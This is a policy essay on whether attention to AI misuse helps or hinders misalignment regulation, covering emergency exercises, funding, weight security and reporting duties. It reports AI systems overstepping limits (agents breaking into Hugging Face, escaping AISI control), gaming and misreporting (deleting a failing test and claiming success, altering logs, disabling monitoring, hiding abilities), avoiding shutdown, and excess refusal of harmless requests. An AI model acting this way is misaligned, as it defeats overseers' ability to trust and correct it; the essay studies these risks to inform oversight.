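The TAKE IT DOWN Act shows how quickly a public body can become responsible for a misuse harm. It covers intimate images, real or AI-generated, published without the subject's consent. President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025, and its criminal ban on knowingly publishing such images took effect immediately, according to IAPP's *TAKE IT DOWN Act*.

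Platforms had a year to prepare. Since 19 May 2026, they have had to remove an image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request (FTC, 2026). They face a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). The FTC also opened a complaints website, and its *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) told platforms to be ready to demonstrate compliance.

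Congress could do this without creating an agency. The FTC has existed since 1914, and the act treats a platform's failure to remove an image as a violation of the agency's existing rules on unfair or deceptive practices. Enforcement is also practical, because a victim can report the image and an official can check whether it is still online after 48 hours.

But the law was less sudden than it looks. AI-generated intimate fakes had circulated online since 2017, and LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy*, a guide for legislators, says nearly all states have banned them.

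The same design would do little about misalignment. If a model hides a dangerous ability from its developer, nobody outside the company knows to file a request, so a regulator would have to inspect without waiting for a complaint. Removing an image within two days also limits the damage, but a model that has escaped may be impossible to recall by then. LawAI argues more generally that preventive rules are more valuable when a harm is hard to reverse.

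This act probably took little away from work on misalignment. Congress passed it with strong support from both parties and made a consumer protection agency responsible for carrying it out, and that agency was not testing models for deception.

### Who would lead in an emergency?

According to the House of Lords Library, the British government commissioned the research organisation RAND to study how to prepare for a loss of control over AI, such as when a model has copied itself to servers in several countries and its developer can't shut it down. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found that governments had no common framework for analysing the risk and no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommended a shared definition, regular exercises by developers,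 and fast, flexible containment measures. They also asked governments to consider making incident reports compulsory.

The EU and California now require reports, but agreed thresholds were still missing a year later. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members in a scenario where criminals used a fictional government-backed model for cyberattacks. Without agreed triggers for a national crisis, the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding.

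These officials rehearsed responses to misuse, although Britain's AISI helped develop the exercises. Senior officials have little time for such events, so the choice of scenario is modest evidence that attention to misuse crowds out misalignment. But the gaps they found, including the lack of independent experts to evaluate a model, would matter just as much if the model had escaped.

RAND had already tried a loss-of-control scenario on a simulated US National Security Council. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report on four runs with different participants. The players first faced a massive cyberattack of unknown origin. About a week later in game time, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through networks worldwide. Players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue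 AI. They also said the United States had not done the thinking needed to plan how to find and shut down compromised systems.

The US government's preparations have focused on cybersecurity. In June 2024, CISA ran its first exercise on an AI incident with companies including Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia. The agency did not disclose the scenario, but an official told Axios that it explored "threats we are seeing now" (*Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, 2024). SecurityWeek reports that one aim was to improve how participants share information about cyber incidents involving AI, and that CISA planned to turn the lessons into a playbook.

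Officials would therefore probably treat an escaped model as a cyberattack at first. President Obama's 2016 directive on major cyber incidents put the FBI in charge of investigating and Homeland Security in charge of helping victims. Agencies could start a response under that directive, but it wouldn't give them guidance on dealing with an attacker that can't be arrested and has no government to negotiate with.

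### Britain's attempt to build a response

The British government recognised loss of control of AI as a risk before it had a plan for it. When asked whether the next National Risk Register would include loss-of-control scenarios, Dan Jarvis, then a Cabinet Office minister, replied that the register treats AI as a chronic risk, meaning a medium- to long-term challenge (Jarvis, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). He added that the technology department's separate AI risk register includes loss of control. According to a 2024 answer republished by Parallel Parliament, a central team owned that separate register, while other departments owned the risks in it. The technology department then closed in 2026, and its work went to three other departments, according to the UK government's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* page.

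After the summer's incidents, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament that the government had committed £115 million from the defence investment plan to two programmes, one on AI biosecurity and one to build a government capability for responding to incidents with AI agents. Funding work on both misuse and misalignment is more consistent with the two complementing each other than with misuse crowding out misalignment, although Narayan's statement doesn't specify how much each programme receives.

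The Cabinet Office would probably coordinate the response to an escaped model, because it organises the government's crisis meetings and has taken over AISI. Its powers would be limited, though. *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, November 2026) identified ten gaps in British policy, including the lack of statutory access to models, enforceable containment during training, mandatory incident reports and a power to stop dangerous systems.

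The government is trying to close part of this gap through a cybersecurity bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that an amendment of 19 October would help officials understand how AI cybersecurity incidents occur and prevent repeats. In the opinion article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) objects that the amendment would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. If Smith is right, the cybersecurity bill could give Britain its first legal power over misaligned models.

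### What an emergency leader would have to do

Which public body should lead the response depends partly on how control of the AI was lost. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes accidental cases, such as many agents interacting too fast for people to intervene, from adversarial ones, in which a system resists attempts to stop it. Accidental cases call for circuit breakers, which are automatic cut-offs that operators install in advance, like trading halts on a stock exchange. Adversarial cases call for escalating steps, from isolating particular machines to shutting down networks and, in the worst case, power supplies.

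A regulator could require circuit breakers now, but more drastic steps need national-security authorisation. No body in the last row of the table could shut down a country's networks on its own authority. The AI Office can take a model off the market, but that would not stop a copy running on a stolen server. California's Cal OES coordinates disaster response, but developers have up to 15 days to report most incidents to it.

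Gruetzemacher warns that even after the system is stopped, dormant copies could survive on other devices and restart once networks return. Someone would have to decide when it was safe to reconnect, under heavy pressure from hospitals and businesses without service.

*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China's general emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. The Strategist, an Australian policy site, calls China the first country to prepare explicitly for AI incidents at the national level, with severity levels and a four-phase response. But "AI security" may include both misuse and loss of control, so the listing doesn't show that China has practised responding to a model that escapes human control.

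### Would one owner be better?

In the EU, the AI Office has a mandate for misalignment and can act before harm occurs. Bodies with partial mandates can also work together. When agents escaped AISI's control in July, AISI supplied knowledge of the models and the NCSC supplied knowledge of networks. This worked because AISI was running the test and could stop it. Neither body could have forced an uncooperative developer to give it access.

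Making a security agency responsible for misalignment could be worse than making no one responsible. In an emergency like the one RAND simulated, an agency that expects foreign attackers might blame the wrong country and start a second crisis. Other departments might also do less because they assume someone else is handling the problem.

A security agency may also define the problem too narrowly. Narayan told Parliament that existing security practices and full monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the summer's incidents. That is a good argument for involving the NCSC but a weaker one for putting it in charge, because a company can't use network security to find out whether its model is falsifying safety research.

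Ownership by the centre of government has a different problem. According to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*, the office that took over AISI also houses a new AI Taskforce meant to speed up the use of AI in public services. In the European exercises, officials hesitated to act against a developer that their own government had funded. An institute inside an office that promotes AI may face similar pressure, though it would also have quick access to the prime minister in an emergency.

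Product liability law could make producers responsible for harm without involving a public agency. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person can claim compensation without proving that the producer was at fault. But only individuals can claim, so a company like Hugging Face could not, and the directive would not cover a research model that never reaches the market.

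Liability can prevent harm too, because developers who expect to pay for damage have a reason to be careful. But LawAI points out that victims bear the losses first and may lack the money to sue. A developer also can't pay more than it owns, which weakens the incentive to prevent the largest disasters. And because courts award damages after the harm, liability doesn't help decide who should switch off a data centre in an emergency.

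### Did misuse cause the gap?

The agencies in the table did not get their powers by drawing attention away from misalignment. Britain outlawed biological weapons in 1974 and the United States passed its main hacking statute in 1986, when few officials had any reason to think about misaligned AI. Agencies were already responsible for AI misuse because AI only gave people new ways to cause harms those agencies handled. This supports independent neglect. So does the fact that no US agency can require developers to test whether their models help people make bioweapons. If attention to misuse were enough to put an agency in charge, this gap would have been the first to close.

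Older regulators of aviation, nuclear and workplace safety do work loosely related to misalignment, because they deal with harm that nobody intended, often before it happens. But their powers depend on a particular kind of machine, site or workplace, and a general-purpose model fits none of these categories well.

Governments can create a new public body to take responsibility for a problem when no existing agency fits. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, notes that early British laws on child labour in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them. Parliament created a factory inspectorate in 1833, with four inspectors for thousands of mills.

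Attention to misuse probably has more influence on which agency becomes responsible for misalignment than on whether policy addresses it at all, as Britain's cybersecurity bill and the US Kill Switch Act suggest. Security agencies already have staff and emergency procedures, so giving them the job is faster than creating a new agency. The drawback is that an agency will likely be made responsible for models that break into networks well before one is made responsible for models that quietly deceive their developers.

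## Whether misalignment belongs in regulation or in research funding

Governments have few rules on misalignment partly because nobody knows how to make an AI model reliably aligned. Some people conclude that research grants are the right policy for now, and that counting laws is a misleading way to measure attention to misalignment. This is a good argument against requiring companies by law to build aligned models, but a much weaker one against duties to test models, report what they do and disclose the results. Public grants for alignment research are also small, and one of the main British programmes has shifted towards cybersecurity.

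### The case for waiting

Safety laws usually require things that companies know how to do and inspectors know how to check. A building inspector can test a fire door, but no one has a comparable test for an AI model's aims. CSIS notes that the researchers who provoke deception and blackmail in laboratory tests cannot fully explain why models behave this way or confidently prevent it. A law requiring aligned models would therefore demand something companies can't deliver. Because models often recognise when they are being tested, a regulator also couldn't tell whether a company had complied.

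Early rules can lock in poor methods too. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor warn that regulation may fix categories in place before a technology has settled. If a law only distinguishes fully automated decisions from all others, companies have less reason to develop forms of oversight that don't require a person to approve each decision. Narayanan and Kapoor present this as a reason for flexible rules, not as a case against regulation.

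Suppose a legislature had required every developer in 2025 to screen its models' written reasoning for signs of deception. CSIS reports that future models may learn to hide their reasoning or leave things out of it. If they did, developers would have to keep paying for screening that no longer worked. Some developers might also train their models to write reasoning that passes the screening.

The forum post *AI Regulation is Unsafe* goes further and argues that governments manage the risks of both misuse and misalignment poorly. It also says that no government would consider regulating misalignment, which the EU's code of practice and California's law have since disproved. Its main complaint, that well-organised groups bend rules in their own favour, applies equally to rules on misuse, so it can't explain why there are fewer rules on misalignment.

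The argument for research is a version of independent neglect. But governments that are waiting for the science should also be paying for it.

### What governments fund

Britain's main grant programme for alignment research is the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute launched in July 2025 with £15 million. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that new partners had raised the total to £27 million by February 2026. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of this, and other companies, charities and foreign governments also contributed, so British taxpayers fund only part of the total. One grant went to LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit, for an AI system that judges what is true without pursuing goals of its own.

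The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. It promised another round for the summer of 2026, but *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme as unlikely this year, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. Such gaps in funding matter if grants are supposed to take the place of rules.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, has committed £59 million to a different approach, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The original 2024 plan was to deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that provides mathematical guarantees about safety. This could limit the damage from a misaligned system even if nobody knew its aims.

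ARIA has since changed course. Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme thesis of May 2026, that AI advanced faster than expected and that international agreement on gatekeepers became less likely. ARIA moved £18 million from machine learning to tools for writing and checking proofs, and its first applications are now in cybersecurity.

ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) gives two reasons for ending the machine-learning work. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive soon without ARIA's help, and he thought ARIA would probably find no suitable team. Misuse was therefore not what ended the work, though Ammann cites AI's growing ability to attack computer systems as a reason for urgency. The new tools could still help against misaligned AI, because software with proven security properties is harder for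 anyone to break into, including a rogue agent.

The episode also supports the case for research over regulation. After a few conversations, ARIA's leaders dropped a plan they no longer believed in, while a legislature that had written gatekeepers into law would have needed much longer to change course.

In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced $10.9 million in support for research on safe AI systems from NSF and the philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. That programme has closed. The main addition in 2026 is AI Forge, which NSF and DARPA developed to carry out the research item in the AI Action Plan.

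DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the programme's research agenda, covers misalignment in some depth. It calls for models that ask for guidance when they are unsure, and for tests that agents can't game by recognising that they are being tested. It also proposes isolated environments designed on the assumption that an agent's goals may differ from its operator's. DARPA justifies this work on national security grounds, and says private industry neglects these problems because solving them offers no immediate commercial payoff.

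The funding is probably modest. DARPA expects to make several awards a year, each worth $750,000 to $3 million or more and lasting up to a year, according to its *AI Forge Program* (2026). Five $3 million awards a year would total $15 million. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, an undated page for participants, lists 129 institutions and no active projects.

### Comparing the sums with spending on misuse

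In October 2026 the British government announced about £600 million of AI funding. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) describes it as largely geared towards health and security threats. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists £165 million for an AI biosecurity initiative and £130 million for two cyber defence projects, a total of £295 million. AISI gets an extra £120 million, which the Treasury does not divide between misuse and misalignment.

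The ratio between the two kinds of spending depends heavily on what counts as funding for misalignment.

| Counted as misalignment funding | Total | Biosecurity and cyber defence (£295 million) relative to it |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project only | £27 million | 10.9 times |
| Also all of Safeguarded AI | £86 million | 3.4 times |
| Also all of AISI's extra money | £206 million | 1.4 times |

The lower two rows overstate spending on alignment, because Safeguarded AI now concentrates on cybersecurity and AISI also studies weapons and hacking. The £295 million also serves purposes other than preventing misuse. It includes £65 million for biological surveillance and medical countermeasures, which would also be useful in a natural epidemic, and better cyber defences protect hospitals from escaped models as well as from criminals. The sums also cover different periods, and building a laboratory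 costs more than paying a few mathematicians. At most, one can infer from these figures that Britain spends several times as much on biological and cyber defence as on research aimed specifically at alignment.

Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, called alignment "under-resourced" in the UK government's press release launching the Alignment Project. This is a problem for the view that grants are the real policy on misalignment. Gaps in the science can explain why there are few laws, but they should lead governments to spend more on research, and the number of grant applicants suggests that researchers could have used the money.

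### What grants leave out

A grant can pay for a better safety method, but it can't make a company use one. Monitoring as thorough as OpenAI's takes a lot of computing power, which a competitor could save by not monitoring.

*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) supports public funding for alignment but describes how it could backfire. Better alignment might push a system into a "dangerous valley", where it is safe enough for its developer to profit from releasing it but not safe enough for the release to benefit society.

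Suppose a release would earn the developer £100 million and benefit nobody else. A failure would cause £10 billion of damage, of which the developer could pay only £1 billion. The developer gains from a release if the chance of failure is below 10%, because its expected loss is then less than £100 million. Society gains only if the chance is below 1%. If research lowers the chance from 20% to 5%, the developer will release a model it would otherwise have held back, and the expected damage will be £500 million. Guest and colleagues suggest licensing as one remedy, because a regulator could then block the release.

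Public researchers also depend on the companies they study. CSIS points out that developers do most of the cutting-edge safety research, alone or with partners, because they have the unreleased models, internal logs and computing power. AI Forge promises universities access to frontier-scale models, but it relies on companies to take part. A legal right of access for independent researchers would therefore make the grants more productive.

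CSIS proposes a mixture of rules and research:

- CAISI, the US testing centre, would develop common templates for classifying and reporting misaligned behaviour.
- Developers would test models in realistic settings before deployment, then monitor them and report incidents.
- Policymakers would require containment now, such as limited permissions, audit logs and human approval for important actions.
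- Public money would support safer training methods, including the system LawZero is building, and the government would require such methods only if they proved effective.

This largely answers the worry about locking in poor methods, because the compulsory parts limit what a model can do and don't prescribe how to train it. But the last step is harder than it looks, because someone has to decide when a training method has proved effective, and a method could appear to work because it teaches models to behave well in tests.

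*Radical Optionality* argues for acting early because nobody knows what advanced AI will be able to do. It proposes building the government's capacity to respond before anyone settles on detailed rules. A regulator that hired its first specialists only after the science had matured would probably be too late.

### Misalignment as an engineering problem

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that misalignment needs special rules. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning the true risk may be zero and research could settle the question. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty.

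Narayanan and Kapoor also expect ordinary caution to catch bad systems early. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it tried to steal them, its owner would shut it down long before trusting it with anything important. This wouldn't catch a model that behaves well until it gains power, but they regard deception as an engineering problem. Developers can inspect a model's internal workings, and better AI also helps them detect deception. The main defences would be outside the model, in secure networks and well-protected infrastructure, which governments need against misuse anyway. On this view, much of the £295 million for biological and cyber defence is also misalignment policy.

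The Hugging Face break-in is evidence against part of this, because it happened during testing, before any customer could try the agents on something less important. But it supports the emphasis on engineering, since ordinary safeguards would have made the break-in much less likely. The critique *AI is not normal technology* argues that initially gradual effects don't make AI similar to earlier technologies, but accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct.

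A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, adds that their argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes. A government that followed this advice would pass laws against some kinds of misuse and leave misalignment mostly to engineers. Its laws would look as though misuse had crowded out misalignment, even if the two had never competed for attention.

Besides research, Narayanan and Kapoor support transparency requirements, adverse event reporting and whistleblower protections, which they think would help however AI develops. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they complain that the US government has taken no concrete action on transparency and auditing, although people on both sides of the debate support these measures. Their research priorities might widen the funding gap, because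 they want more work on how criminals and other attackers actually use AI.

### A duty to report deception

Reporting is a good example of a duty that needs no solution to alignment. California already requires developers to report some deception, but only if it also shows an increased risk of catastrophe. A broader rule could work like this:

1. The developer regularly compares what its models tell their overseers with what the logs show they did.
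2. If a model has altered a log, disabled monitoring or otherwise hidden its actions, the developer reports the case within 15 days.
3. For other false accounts, the developer sends the regulator a total every three months, along with the number of tasks it checked.
4. The developer updates its reports when it learns the cause.

Suppose a developer tells an agent to repair a program that fails a test. The agent deletes the test and tells its supervisor that the program now works. The logs show that the claim is false, so the developer can count the case without deciding whether the agent meant to deceive anyone. If the agent had also erased the record of the deletion from the logs, the developer would have to report the case separately.

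Comparing companies requires knowing the number of tasks. If one company finds 40 false accounts in 10 million tasks and another finds 4 in 100,000, the second has a tenth as many cases but ten times the rate.

Reports like these would show whether deception is becoming more common and warn other developers about new forms of it. They would also give grant-funded researchers real cases to study and let officials check the claims in companies' own risk reports. OpenAI already publishes some reports of misaligned behaviour voluntarily, so such reporting is feasible.

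The duty would not make models more honest, and it would miss deception that nobody detects. A low total could mean that a company's models are honest or that its monitoring is poor. Companies could lower their totals by checking less carefully, so the rule would need a minimum standard of monitoring and penalties for concealing cases. Without these, the totals could create what Guest and colleagues call a false sense of security. The developer would also learn little about copies of its models that other people run on their own machines. The regulator would need a separate power to act on what it learned, because a developer could report a deceptive model accurately and release it anyway.

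## Whether attention to misuse helps or hinders misalignment policy

Attention to misuse helps misalignment policy when it leads to measures that work whether or not someone told the model to do harm. For example, security that protects a model's weights from theft can also stop the model from copying itself elsewhere. Filtering users' requests helps less, since a misaligned model can do harm without a harmful request. Some protections against misuse could make misaligned models harder to correct, though the evidence for this is mostly theoretical.

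### The case for complementarity

The argument that attention to misuse helps has three premises:

1. Misuse wins political support more easily than misalignment, because it has culprits and victims.
2. That support pays for testing, security and incident reporting.
3. Testing, security and reporting also protect against misaligned models.

If all three are true, worry about misuse should help misalignment policy, as long as misalignment work doesn't lose more staff, money or time than it gains.

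Alarm about hacking preceded both the June 2026 US order and Germany's decision to found an institute, which supports the first premise. But misalignment can also draw attention without misuse once it has harmed someone. The day after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Fatimah (2026) reported renewed attention to the risks of advanced AI in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*.

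### Guarding the weights

Protection against theft attracts political support because the likely thief is a foreign state. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts which areas of AI security mattered most. A national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI came first. Yet according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. This suggests that a risk can become a top priority without a publicly confirmed case if the culprit is familiar.

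Shah and colleagues want to guard model weights both to prevent misuse and to protect developers' intellectual property, so companies would do some of this work even if nobody worried about misuse.

The second premise is weaker here, because political support has not yet led to enough security. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some developers had promised to protect their model weights against crime syndicates and insiders, while others had made no public promise. The best-resourced attackers might still get into AI data centres, and closing the gaps would take large investments in equipment, staff and buildings. Participants in Gekker and colleagues' exercise ranked public-private partnerships sixth in importance, as a way to achieve more security than one organisation can manage.

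Any money that governments and companies spend on weight security is also useful against misalignment. Suppose a model's weights fill 2,000 gigabytes, and the data centre lets only 10 gigabytes a day leave the servers that hold them. Copying the weights out would take 200 days, whether the sender was a spy, a bribed engineer or the model itself. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the EU's security rules already cover theft by both people and models.

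Gekker and colleagues' participants also took rogue models seriously. They ranked permission rules for AI agents third in importance, and research on AI systems that attack their own hosting infrastructure fifth in cost-effectiveness. One co-author's company sells tools for overseeing agents, but the participants did the ranking.

But weight security has limits against a capable model. According to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), in two 2026 reports Anthropic claimed protection against non-state attackers and unsophisticated insiders, but not against sophisticated insiders or nation states. A model that helps write its developer's code may know the company's systems better than most employees, so it could well count as a sophisticated insider. Weight security also doesn't prevent harm that a model can cause without moving its weights, as when OpenAI's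 agents broke into Hugging Face.

### Filtering users' requests

The first two premises hold for filters. Anyone can see why a chatbot shouldn't explain how to make a nerve agent, and companies pay for safeguards against such requests because their own frameworks require protection before they release a dangerous model.

The argument fails at the third premise. A filter screens for harmful requests. If an engineer asks an agent to tidy up some training code and the agent disables its own monitoring, the filter won't catch it, because the request was harmless.

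Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that developers' staff may also work with "helpful-only" models, which lack the safety filters of public models. Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, and filters on the public's requests could not reduce the risk from that internal use.

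OpenAI's July test with reduced safeguards is another example. A strict filter on requests would probably have blocked the whole test, so a developer that wants to measure hacking ability has to switch such filters off. The developer then needs some other protection against what the model does.

### Misuse by insiders

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a co-author of Gekker's, argues that the word "misuse" covers two very different threats. Terrorists and other weak actors might gain new destructive abilities. People who are already powerful might also use AI to gain far more power over everyone else, for example if the head of an AI company tried to become a dictator or a government used AI to make its rule permanent. Most discussion of misuse assumes that the offender is an outsider.

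Training a model to refuse dangerous requests helps against terrorists, but not much against people who can order an unfiltered, or "helpful-only", version. Better computer security doesn't stop them either if they are authorized to use the model. Shlegeris worries that people justify work on misuse by citing terrorists, then talk as if that work also addressed the abuse of power, which he considers the greater concern. Refusals still create an obstacle if the company strictly limits who may use a helpful-only version, which partly answers his concern.

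This gap matters for misalignment because a model that works inside the company that developed it resembles an employee more than a customer. Delaney and colleagues recommend that companies ask whether both employees and models have the means, motive and opportunity to do harm. The table gives examples of the evidence they suggest, and the last column shows the extent to which work on rogue employees also helps with models.

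| Question | Evidence about employees | Evidence about models | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means | What internal models add to public ones; resistance to jailbreaks | Tests of hacking, research ability and covert reasoning | Partial |
| Motive | Vetting; records of security violations | Fake opportunities to misbehave; past misconduct; study of internal activity | Little |
| Opportunity | Access controls; logs | Permissions; monitoring; tests of the controls | Strong |

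An access rule can stop both employees and AI agents from changing a safety test, but a background check can't reveal a model's aims. Delaney and colleagues expect that as models improve, arguments that they lack the means to do harm will weaken, and that arguments about motive will become the most important in the long run. If they are right, misalignment policy will benefit less and less from measures designed for human offenders and will depend more on tests of a model's propensity to do harm.

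Insider threats and misaligned models also call for different levels of public disclosure. Delaney and colleagues want companies to describe their protections against rogue staff in a confidential annex for regulators, because the details would help a malicious employee. They consider reports on misbehaving models more suitable for a public summary. A government that kept both kinds of report secret for security reasons would deprive outside researchers of useful evidence.

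### Does it matter who gives the order?

In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on research at OpenAI, Ngo (2024) proposes dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. A misused agent starts doing harm because a person tells it to, and a misaligned agent starts without being told, but after that the two look much the same.

Ngo supports this with several technical parallels. Monitoring a model's behaviour takes much the same infrastructure as monitoring how people use it. Looking for a model that will suddenly turn against its developer is similar to looking for a planted backdoor, since in both cases some unknown input changes the model's behaviour completely. Hidden messages between AI systems resemble jailbreaks, except that an AI system writes the input.

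Ngo thinks it matters more who the actor is and how much power it has. If terrorists are the main biological threat, a government may want to keep powerful models closed. If the main threat is a state's weapons programme, which will have AI anyway, open models might help everyone else defend themselves. Similarly, a misaligned model on a single server is a different problem from one that serves a million customers or runs throughout a major army. Ngo therefore suggests a category of "misaligned coalitions", meaning groups of people and AI systems that try to seize power illegitimately, whether the people or the AIs are in charge.

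This is a good argument for shared monitoring but a weaker one for shared laws and tests, because a prosecutor who has to prove intent needs to know whether a person told the model to act, while a tester needs to know whether the model would act without being told to.

Research priorities also overlap less than Ngo's parallels suggest. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends addressing misuse of open-weight models by filtering dangerous material out of training data and testing what happens when someone retrains a model for harm. Its priorities for loss of control include tests that still work when a model recognises them, and ways to verify that AI systems supervising other AI systems are trustworthy. Filtering training data would also make a rogue model less knowledgeable about pathogens, but tests of malicious retraining reveal little about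 what a model does unprompted.

### When the two aims conflict

Reducing the risk of misalignment may increase the risk of misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung discuss future AI that surpasses people at virtually all intellectual work. They argue that a misaligned system of this kind might disempower humanity in pursuit of its own goals, but that it would also be hard to misuse, because nobody could rely on it to carry out a long plan. Aligning the system with its users or designers would remove that obstacle.

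They don't think this trade-off follows from the meaning of "alignment". A system that served the interests of everyone would leave nobody out to be harmed, and a system might be aligned enough not to seize power without being obedient enough to help a dictator. Their claim is about techniques in current use, and they give two main examples:

- Training on feedback teaches models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make a model more useful to criminals as well. Harmlessness is supposed to prevent this, but users find ways around it, and a small amount of further training can remove it.
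- Representation engineering changes a model's internal activity to make it, say, more honest. The same method can make it more dishonest. For now this mostly requires access to the model's internals, so the danger comes from designers, thieves and anyone who can download the weights.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also name work that should avoid the trade-off. Robustness research tries to keep a model's behaviour stable on unusual or hostile inputs, and control methods limit the damage an untrusted model can do. Many governance measures should reduce both risks, including less racing between developers, independent risk assessments, clearer liability and identity checks on people who rent computing power. Identity checks would presumably also hinder an escaped model looking for servers. However, they expect more public money for alignment research to run into the trade-off, which is a problem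 for anyone who sees research grants as the main policy on misalignment.

Work on alignment could therefore increase misuse. Attention to misuse would hurt misalignment policy if measures against misuse also increased the risk of misalignment, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung give some grounds for thinking they could. A model that preserves its own goals may be harder for a criminal to redirect, but it would also be harder for its developer to correct. Keeping weights secret stops criminals from downloading them, but it also denies access to independent safety researchers. The Hugging Face staff faced a milder version of this problem when commercial models refused to help them analyse the attack.

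A recent experiment suggests that the trade-off isn't fixed, at least in small models. In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) had Claude Opus 5 generate about 18,000 stories and advice conversations that illustrate Anthropic's written principles for its models. They generated a similar collection from a handbook on careful work with no moral content. They then trained a small add-on for a model on each collection and subtracted the second add-on from the first to isolate the effect of the principles.

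The result reduced both problems, although the add-ons' training included no harmful requests. In the main model, it improved resistance to jailbreaks spread over several messages by roughly 30 percentage points. It also almost eliminated cases where the model leaked embarrassing information to reach a goal or avoid a shutdown. A simpler technique that pushes a model towards refusing harmful requests also improved its scores on several tests of misalignment. A model's own tendency to refuse may therefore help reduce misalignment, even though an external filter does not.

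Along with these gains, the models refused 10 to 18 percentage points more of the harmless requests in tests of excessive caution. The largest model had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model, and good scores on misalignment tests could partly reflect models recognising the tests. The method also fits Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's warning about designers, because whoever runs the model can turn the add-on down and could presumably train another one on a handbook for criminals.

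### Could misalignment get too much attention?

Attention to misalignment could also draw attention away from misuse. In their October 2026 review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues warn that overestimating the risk of loss of control may divert regulators from "more immediate and measurable harms". They add that if regulators underestimate the risk, protections may fall behind what models can do.

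The review covers 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception, reward hacking and autonomous replication. Three of the authors scored each study on whether it measured the right property, whether it covered all of that property and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. One failing score made a finding "speculative". Findings with mostly middling scores were rated "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on whether they were evidence for or against the property. A "highly plausible" finding needed good scores on at least two of the three questions.

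Six properties were rated weakly plausible. Autonomous replication was rated speculative because the two studies of it disagreed. Situational awareness, a model's ability to understand its own circumstances, was rated weakly implausible. These labels describe the quality and direction of the evidence, so "weakly plausible" does not mean "unlikely".

The labels also depend on how strict the scorers are. All three scorers agreed on 60% of the scores. Under stricter scoring, strategic deception would be the only property still rated weakly plausible. More generous scoring would raise both strategic deception and agency (the ability to plan and act independently) to highly plausible.

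The review doesn't assess any of the incidents of 2026. Uuk and colleagues stopped looking for studies in August 2025. They cover models available up to the middle of that year and cite later work only for context, so some of their findings are out of date. None of the 19 studies got a good score for realism, but the break-in at Hugging Face involved reward hacking and a real victim. The low rating for situational awareness also fits poorly with AISI's later results on how often Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test. The break-in weakens the objection that misaligned behaviour appears only in artificial tests, though it wasn't a controlled study and provides little evidence about whether a model would seek power.

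Uuk and colleagues offer no evidence that concern about loss of control has diverted regulators. Little such concern appears in US federal documents, and the experiments with news headlines found no distraction from immediate harms. According to the review, tests of persuasion and replication are also useful against misuse, so spending on them would still help address other risks.

Uuk and colleagues' advice on evidence is more useful than their warning about diversion. Misuse has simpler causes than loss of control and is easier to demonstrate, so a regulator that demands the same standard of proof for every risk will tend to prioritise misuse even if loss of control is just as dangerous. Uuk and colleagues also want regulators to analyse the two risks separately. This seems to contradict Ngo, but a company could run one monitoring system for both and still test separately for what criminals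 can do with a model and what the model does unprompted.

### What decides the overall effect

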